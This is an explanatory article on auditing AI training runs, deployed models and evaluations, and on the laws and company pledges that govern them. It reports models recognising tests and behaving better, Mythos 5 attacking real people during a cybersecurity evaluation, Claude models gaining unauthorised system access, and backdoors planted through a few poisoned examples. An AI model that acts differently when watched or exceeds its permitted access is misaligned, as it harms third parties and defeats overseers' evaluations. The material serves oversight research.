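| 100 | 64% |
| 300 | 95% |

Sampling therefore works well against a trainer who fakes much of a run to save money, but badly against one who needs to change very little. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues point out in *OPEN-1B* (2026) that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. If those examples all fit into one step, the auditor has a 1 percent chance of recomputing that step.

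The formula also assumes that a false step exceeds the tolerance and that the trainer fixed the checkpoints before learning which ones the auditor would choose. The trainer can do this by publishing the checkpoints' hashes in advance.

In their main procedure, Jia and colleagues check the largest updates in each pass through the data rather than a random sample, because forged runs tend to contain unusually large updates. The k/N formula doesn't apply to this procedure, and a trainer who knows how updates are chosen can try to keep the false ones small.

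### Making different machines agree

An auditor wouldn't need a tolerance if all machines that ran the training correctly produced the same bits. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh achieved this on three types of NVIDIA GPU in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). Their software computes in 64-bit format and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the network. This removes most of the differences between machines, except in numbers close to a rounding boundary.

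If values are rounded to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU gets 2.4999 while the auditor's gets 2.5001, the trainer rounds down to 2 and the auditor would round up to 3. To prevent this mismatch, the trainer logs rounding directions. The auditor finds "down" in the log and also uses 2.

But copying every direction would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both should round to 2, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would get 1. The trainer therefore logs "ignore" when a number is very close to its rounded value.

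With this log, all three GPU types produced identical weights for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. The auditor needed at most about 25 corrections per training step. A dishonest trainer could still choose which way to round the borderline numbers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

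In this scheme, the auditor repeats the entire training run. The scheme saves computation when the two sides disagree and a judge has to decide who is right. Both sides hash their checkpoints, then combine the hashes in pairs until one is left. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes that were combined to produce them, halving the disputed part of the run each time. With 10,000 checkpoints, they need about 14 comparisons to find where the runs first diverged, and the judge reruns only that part. Exact agreement also helps an auditor who samples steps, because there is no longer a tolerance within which a false step could go undetected.

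### Sharing the work, or moving it to the trainer

Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn applied exact agreement to Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can replay one of its pretraining steps on an ordinary GPU or CPU and expect identical bits. For this, the software adds numbers in the same order on every machine. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so dividing the work differently doesn't change it. The order of the training text doesn't depend on the number of GPUs either.

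One person can't feasibly replay the whole run, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many auditors each certify some steps. The total work is still at least that of one full rerun, and somebody has to coordinate the auditors. If auditors chose steps at random and performed as many checks as there are steps, about 37 percent of the steps would go unchecked.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that instead puts most of the work on the trainer. A program runs alongside training, records a fingerprint of the weights at every update, and replays random updates as training proceeds. It computes the fingerprint by projecting each weight matrix onto a smaller set of fixed directions and hashing the result. Liu and Sharma prove that changing only a few weights will almost certainly alter the fingerprint, so a cheater would have to change many weights at once, which a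 replay is more likely to expose.

Outsiders can then check the record with little computation, and can even test whether the training data included a particular test question. But the program runs on the trainer's own computers, and its practical version depends on the trainer being unable to forge or alter it.

Cryptographic proofs avoid that assumption. The trainer produces a proof that an update followed the declared procedure, and others can verify it without repeating the calculation or seeing the data. But these methods can be slow. In 2024, one took 22 minutes per update for a network of 10 million weights. A 2025 method takes less than a second for a network of that size, but Liu and Sharma still consider such methods too slow for practical use.

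| Approach | Model tested | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logged rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | Up to 117 million weights | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor's rerun 1.3 to 1.7 times |
| Fixed order of arithmetic (*Verde* (2025), which uses Gensyn's software library) | About 1 billion weights | About 60 percent |
| Fingerprints and random replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion weights | Up to 19 percent more time and 11 percent more memory |

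The figures come from different hardware and software, so they can't be used to rank the methods precisely. They are also for models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

### Reproducible builds for models

Software developers faced a similar problem long before language models. A company may publish a program's source code, but users usually download a finished file, and a compromised server could have added code that isn't in the published source. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Projects such as Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, have spent years making their builds reproducible.

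Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that AI needs the same practice. The "source" of a model would include the exact training data, code, settings, starting weights, software versions and hardware. Hatta also wants independent organisations to rebuild models and publish the hashes, much as testers already do for Debian. For systems that modify themselves, the developer would have to log every change, and each new version would have to remain verifiable. Hatta acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that new versions remain verifiable.

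Releasing a model openly doesn't by itself let others rebuild it exactly. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system, which won't have identical weights. Even the highest tier of the Linux Foundation's openness framework, which requires the raw data, checkpoints and logs, doesn't guarantee an identical rebuild. Developers often can't publish all their data because it contains personal information or other people's copyrighted work.

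Hatta accepts that requiring a full rebuild of a trillion-weight model would be unrealistic at 2026 prices, and suggests letting third parties rebuild samples of the training run instead. Sampling brings back the k/N problem.

A successful rebuild shows that the declared inputs produced the published weights, but it doesn't show that those inputs were good. If the published data contain a backdoor, every rebuild will reproduce it.

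### Does a service run the model it names?

All these methods concern how a model was made, but most people use models through a company's servers. If the weights are public, users can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the service's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin call this model equality testing.

In the simplest version, a tester asks the trusted copy and the service the same yes-or-no question many times. If the copy answers "yes" 55 percent of the time and the service 45 percent, the tester needs about 390 answers from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by the same sample-size formula as for training runs. If the service answers "yes" only 25 percent of the time, about 40 from each are enough.

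Longer answers rarely match word for word, so the tester needs a measure of how similar two texts are. A permutation test can then show whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance:

1. The tester measures the average difference between the service's answers and the trusted copy's.
2. A computer shuffles all the answers into two new groups, measures the difference again, and repeats this thousands of times.
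3. If the original difference is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the systems differ.

This needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on services that don't reveal log probabilities.

*DiFR* (2025) describes a more direct check. The tester requests answers at temperature zero, then replays them on the trusted copy to see whether the copy would have chosen the same tokens. At each step the copy continues from the service's own text, so the rest of the answer can still be compared after an early difference. An honest service should disagree with the copy only where two tokens are nearly tied, while a systematic fault will cause repeated disagreements. The paper cites a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the service from choosing the most likely tokens.

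Exact arithmetic would make this check stricter. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system that lets a user recompute randomly chosen operations or tokens, even on different hardware, and compare hashes with the server's. Checking everything would take as much computation as running the model locally, so in practice the user again relies on a sample.

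A match shows that a test of that sensitivity found no difference on those prompts at that time. It doesn't prove that the weights are identical. If a backdoor affects one prompt in a million, 10,000 random prompts will miss it 99 percent of the time. The provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

A mismatch does not prove cheating, since a different number format or a hidden system prompt could also cause it. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, hourly tests of an honest service will produce more than one false alarm a day on average.

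The method also requires a trusted copy of the model. For closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude, only the company has one, so outsiders can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones.

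## What can an audit miss?

An audit can miss runs that a team never recorded. It can also confirm that the team followed its procedure even though the result is false. Its findings may not apply after the developer retrains the model. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, accurate records of that test can still mislead. Auditors may also lack the access, independence or skill to find what is wrong. Each problem has at least a partial remedy, but several remedies require new runs or tests as well as better records.

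### Reporting the best of 20 runs

Suppose a training method's scores average 60 points, with a standard deviation of 5. A team runs it 20 times with different seeds and reports only the best run. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 averages about 1.87 standard deviations, or 9.3 points, above the mean. The team can therefore expect to report about 69.3 for a method that averages 60.

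A single run has a 96.9 percent chance of scoring below 69.3, but the chance that all 20 do is only about 53 percent (0.969²⁰ ≈ 0.53). For n runs with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is

E[best] = μ + σ · ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

In this formula, φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. The term Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that the other n − 1 runs all score below x, and the factor n is there because any of the n runs could be the best.

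| Number of runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | In points, if σ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 |

Reporting only a method's best run can make the method look better than it is. If methods A and B are equally good, but a team runs A once and B four times and reports B's best score, it can expect B to lead by about five points.

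An auditor with the full run log would find this quickly, because the 20 scores average about 60 and the paper reports 69.3. But if the team deletes the other 19 entries before handing over the log, the auditor sees only the run that scored 69.3, and every number in the paper matches the files. A hash chain would expose the deletion only if the team had already anchored those entries elsewhere, and it can't reveal runs that nobody logged.

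The best remedy is to compare the log with records that the team doesn't control. If one run takes 64 GPU-hours and the cloud provider billed the team for 1,280, the auditor can ask what the rest of the computing produced. The team then has to explain the difference, and it may have a good reason, such as another project.

A second team can detect the inflation without any log by training the method again. The average of five new runs will probably be close to 60, with a standard error of 2.2 points. That is good evidence that 69.3 overstates what the method normally achieves. It doesn't prove that anyone hid runs, because an honest team that trained only once would score at least 69.3 about 3 percent of the time.

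Researchers who must select a best case can avoid some of this inflation by measuring it again on new data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) looked for the prompts on which a model most often failed to refuse. They chose the prompts using half of the model's answers and measured the failure rate on the other half, so luck in the first half couldn't inflate the measured rate. The team with 20 runs could likewise choose its best model on one set of questions and report its score on another. This would remove the inflation from luck in testing, but the chosen model could still owe part of its score to a lucky training run.

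Records can also be incomplete by accident. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them through an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator, and the missing transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other incident of similar or greater severity.

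Preparing for an outside review therefore helped complete the record, but Anthropic still held the transcripts and ran the searches. OpenAI and Meta had made similar disclosures. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting the incidents but points out that outsiders could not discover, reproduce or verify them.

### Following the procedure and getting the wrong answer

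A team can log every run, follow its plan and still reach a false conclusion. For example, no check of whether researchers had followed their stated method would have revealed the faults that Limozin and colleagues found in training software.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits tend to drift towards checking an organisation's systems for controlling its work, rather than the work itself. He called this the "control of control". It happened in British public services such as health and education, where audits had spread rapidly, because auditors couldn't observe most of the work or easily judge its quality. An auditor might confirm that a hospital has a complaints procedure and reviews its complaints every month, without finding out whether patients get good treatment.

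Power thought audits could affect an organisation in two ways. Staff may produce paperwork for the auditors while the real work goes on as before, or they may change the work itself to suit the audit, at the expense of its original purpose. In both cases a good report reassures the public, although nobody has checked what the public cares about. When an audited organisation fails, people tend to call for more auditing and rarely question whether audits work.

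The same thing could easily happen with AI. Suppose a company requires a safety board to approve every release, and an auditor finds 12 releases and 12 signed approvals. The company has followed its rule, but the auditor doesn't know whether the board read the test results or whether the tests could have detected a dangerous model. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) describes a related problem, Goodhart's law, in which a measure becomes a worse guide to the goal behind it when people optimise for it. For example, a company that counts completed safety reviews may end up with many quick ones.

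Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on its model, which is the case for process audits. Testing the model can't show, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every deployment or how staff respond to worrying behaviour. A process audit can also help with cases that no auditor will look at, because a gap in monitoring affects future models as well as the current one.

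Auditors can answer much of Power's objection by testing whether a control works, not just whether it exists. They might insert 100 simulated dangerous actions into a company's ordinary traffic, then count how many the monitor reports and how many of those reports staff act on. If the monitor reports 70, the auditors know it missed 30, which they couldn't have learned from a written monitoring policy. The result still covers only the kinds of danger they thought to simulate.

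### After the developer retrains the model

An audit of a model's behaviour applies to one set of weights. Chang and colleagues found that repeating pretraining from the same seed produced models that refused different requests. So if a developer retrains a model, an auditor has to check again that it refuses dangerous requests, even if the developer changed nothing on purpose.

Some findings carry over better than others:

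| Finding from the first audit | Does it still hold after retraining? |
|---|---|
| The training data contain none of the test questions | Yes, if hashes show that neither the data nor the test has changed |
| The grading program marks answers correctly | Probably, unless the new model formats its answers in a way the program can't read |
| The team logged every run | Only for the earlier runs |
| The model scored 65 percent | Unknown until someone tests the new model |
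| The model refused a particular request | Unknown until someone tests the new model |

A chain of custody can show the auditor that the served weights have changed, but not how the new ones behave. The simplest remedy is to rerun the old tests on every new version, which usually costs far less than the training did. These tests will catch the return of a known problem but may miss a new one, because the auditor chose them with the old model in mind.

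An auditor could instead try to certify the training procedure by testing several models it produces. But if ten retrained models all pass, the auditor can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 26 percent of such models would fail (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Ten large training runs take a lot of compute for such a weak guarantee, so it normally makes more sense to test each model before release. The exception is training that anyone can repeat bit for bit, because the repeated run gives the same weights and the earlier findings still apply.

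### Models that recognise a test

Safety evaluations are meant to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, but the prediction can fail if the model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports on tests of models before release. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a check on whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96 percent of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the same figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

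A model can consider that possibility and then behave as it would have anyway, so the 96 percent figure doesn't show how far the test results were off. Anthropic has tried to get closer to measuring this by using tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic found signs of this in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

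An invented example shows why more testing doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 4 percent of ordinary conversations but only 0.2 percent of those it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 90 percent of tests. The measured rate will be

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 4% = 0.58%

which is about a seventh of the true rate. If testers run 100,000 conversations, their 95 percent confidence interval will be about 0.53 to 0.63 percent, so they will have a very precise estimate of the wrong number. Another laboratory could repeat the test and get almost the same result. An auditor could confirm that the records are complete and every calculation is correct. None of this would bring the estimate closer to 4 percent.

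The underlying problem is validity, or whether a test supports the claims based on it. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. It gives the example of a paper claiming that a treatment suppresses the production of a protein, because treated cells contain less of it. Even if the measurement is right, the cells might be making just as much of the protein and breaking it down faster. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* similarly advises policymakers to compare what a developer claims with what it tested. An auditor who only compares a paper with its files will miss this kind of mismatch.

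Researchers can measure some of the effect by changing a clue and keeping the task the same. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, did this by varying clues about the user's identity. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI laboratory employee. Some older models mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the change in behaviour harder to notice.

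Evaluators can also disagree about what caused an improvement. AISI and Anthropic both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

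Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is being tested, because a dangerous model could also behave well in that situation.

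Evaluators have proposed several remedies:

- **More realistic tests.** UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment, so that a model has fewer clues. A more capable model may still find some.
- **Access to the model's internals.** Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need white-box access, which means access to the model's weights and internal activity as well as its answers. They could then look for signs of awareness that the model doesn't mention.
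- **Checks during real use.** Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accepts that testing before release is necessary, but argues for relying more on gradual release, live monitoring and the handling of incidents.

Checks during real use deal most directly with the problem of a model recognizing a test, because the model is in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited about 30 AI companies, also wants auditors to sample a model's behavior without the model detecting the audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Both are right, since sampling shows how the model behaves when nobody has arranged the situation, but a test can create an emergency that rarely occurs in ordinary use.

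Tests are still worth running despite these weaknesses. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that trusting evaluations and ignoring them are both mistakes. Even the invented test above would reveal serious danger if the measured rate rose from 0.58 percent to 5 percent.

### Access, independence and skill

Outside auditors depend on the developer for much of what they examine. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that external evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. A developer can also refuse access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had previously worked together.

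How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, treats the ability to send requests and observe answers as the minimum. That may be enough to measure how often a model answers questions correctly. Having the weights helps an auditor find out whether further training could remove a model's safeguards. To find out whether the model saw the test questions, an auditor needs information about the training data.

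Access doesn't guarantee a useful audit. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point about companies' promises to open their operations to outside evaluators. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can get as little done as one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. People can supply the reasons that automatic logs leave out.

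Developers have legitimate reasons for keeping some material confidential. Full weights would let a thief copy the model, a detailed account of a security flaw could help attackers, and user conversations contain private information. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators could publish their findings, but that Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary. He said the company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions would still be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

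"Proprietary" is the hardest of these categories to judge from outside, because it could cover almost anything about how a company trains its models. A sensible compromise is to let auditors see the confidential material under secure conditions and publish their conclusions without it, similar to STREAM's rule for dangerous details. AVERI, an auditing organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The auditor's independence matters more under this arrangement, because readers can't check the confidential evidence themselves and have to trust the auditor's judgement.

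That independence can conflict with close access. Apollo Research supports placing outside evaluators inside companies (covered in the next section) because tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise earlier in development. Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo worries that auditors who have a desk at the company and join the staff for drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends.

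Commercial interests are a problem for AI evaluation. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) point out that the companies that build and sell AI also play a key part in designing and promoting its evaluations, which serve as marketing as well as governance. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims still rely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Separating payment from selection would reduce an auditor's incentive to please the company, but the company could still limit the auditor's access.

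Diakopoulos suggests that when the team that built a product also examines it, "evaluation" or "assurance" may be a more accurate name than "audit". An internal unit can still do valuable work if it has enough power and independence from that team.

A willing and independent auditor may still lack the necessary skills. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because nobody can properly audit work they don't understand. Fortune (2026) notes that most expertise in the safety of the most advanced AI is inside the companies that build it, so auditors may have to recruit from the firms they examine. Legal requirements for independent audits could draw more specialists into the field, but not immediately.

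Even an accurate audit only provides information, and Diakopoulos emphasises that somebody else has to act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86 percent) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, that the company explicitly linked to the finding. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, so the figure doesn't show that they ignored 86 percent of the findings, but outsiders can't tell whether a problem was fixed without a public response.

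## Do laws and company commitments ask for reruns or for records?

Most AI laws require companies to keep or publish records, but few require an outsider to check them. None of the rules below requires a company to repeat a training run. A voluntary European code comes closest, because it calls for safety evaluations that other people could reproduce. For medical software that keeps changing, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead approves the method for making and testing future versions before they exist.

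| Instrument | What companies must do | Who checks from outside | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Write technical documentation and keep logs | An approved body for some systems; most providers of stand-alone systems assess themselves | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Run reproducible evaluations and document them | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | August 2025 |
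| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | No audit required | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No audit required | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same | An independent auditor every year from 2028 | January 2027 |
| FDA change control plan (optional) | Test each update by an approved method | The FDA reviews the method in advance | In use |
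| White House accord (voluntary) | Set up a safety team and internal controls | An auditor the company hires | 31 December 2026 |

### Documentation and logs in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or judges whether someone can repay a loan. Before selling one, the provider must document how it built the system, what data and computing it used, and how it tested the result. The documentation must include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and the provider must keep it for ten years after the system goes on sale.

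The system must also log events automatically while it runs, and the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified it. A lending system's log could meet the general requirement without containing enough information to rerun an old decision. The Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime, but it does not require them to give the same output each time they receive the same input.

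National authorities can demand the documentation and the training data. They can demand source code only if they need it to determine whether the system complies and the other material is not enough.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, confirms that the amendments are in force.

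### A code that asks for reproducible evaluations

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules that the EU did not postpone. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. For the most capable models, the code requires evaluations with internal validity (the test measures what it should), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. It uses "reproducibility" much as the National Academies do, to mean that the same inputs, computer code and test conditions should give consistent results. The reproducibility requirement covers the evaluation of a finished model, not its training.

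Signatories also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can read these samples, but five are too few to check the grading. If a grading program marked 5 percent of answers wrongly, five random samples would have only a 23 percent chance of including at least one wrongly marked answer (1 − 0.95⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples.

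The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself, through an API or with deeper access, if the developer's documents are not enough. It took on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026. The legal-technology site ComplexDiscovery notes that the postponement did not change this date. The office's power to evaluate models could lead to actual reruns by someone the developer did not choose.

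### Three American states

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it can, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

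New York's legislature came closer to requiring reruns. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, which has no such requirement. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

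Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than its models, which may change several times between audits.

### Approving an update before it exists

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device in the United States normally needs a new authorisation. That would be slow for software that improves whenever the manufacturer retrains it. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes and how the manufacturer will make them. The process works like this:

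1. The manufacturer describes each planned change, such as retraining the model on images from a new type of scanner. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.
2. It writes a protocol for each change. The protocol covers how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version against fixed pass marks, install the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
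4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.
5. For each update, the manufacturer follows the protocol and records the results. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. If it fails, the plan gives no permission to release it.

Suppose a program detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Its protocol requires a test on 400 new images of collapsed lungs, and the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate must be at least 90 percent. A retrained version that detects 372 of them passes, because its rate is 93 percent and its interval runs from about 90.5 to 95.5 percent. A version that detects 368 fails, because its rate is 92 percent but its interval starts at about 89.3 percent.

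This avoids much of the difficulty of exact replication, because the manufacturer repeats the test for every version and nobody has to repeat the training. Two retraining runs can end with different weights, and either version is acceptable if it passes.

The protocol still has to account for repeated attempts, such as when a team reports only its best run. A version that truly detects only 89 percent of collapsed lungs has about a 0.8 percent chance of passing this test. If the manufacturer trains 20 such versions and tests each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is about 15 percent. An inspector would therefore need the records of the other 19 attempts. If the manufacturer instead reuses the same images, its developers may gradually fit the model to them. The FDA's guidance therefore covers how manufacturers keep test data separate from training data.

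The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. A major change normally requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned it before the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The FDA reviews a medical device's plan itself, but many providers under the AI Act will assess their own.

Neither rule would work easily for a general chatbot. The X-ray program has one task and a measurable error rate, whereas a chatbot's users may ask it for anything, so no short list of pass marks covers its intended use. A device maker that builds on another company's hosted model also needs a fixed snapshot or a contract that guarantees notice of updates, because it can't run its protocol on an update it doesn't know about.

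### Deadlines in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets it out:

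- **By 31 December 2026**, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an external auditor, and announces a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It also aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. An auditor hired in December may also have no minimum standards to audit against until the end of January.

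### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI had already begun to let outside assessors work inside their offices. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. In November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms differ, even between assessors at the same company:

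| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations |
| Publication | Publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One public report, covering released models only |
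| Redaction | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

All three assessors can tell readers if redactions affected their conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why this matters. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The report includes a table of which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR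 adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be more valuable, but it is harder to get when the evidence is redacted.

The arrangement did let an outsider disagree in public. METR compared Anthropic's published report on the risks of automated research with a private version and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Rerunning a benchmark could not have settled whether they had, because that depended on how to interpret many kinds of internal evidence together.

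OpenAI's terms are tighter. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's, although Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves which of its staff take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish results about any such model. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so the public depends on that committee to act on any serious findings.

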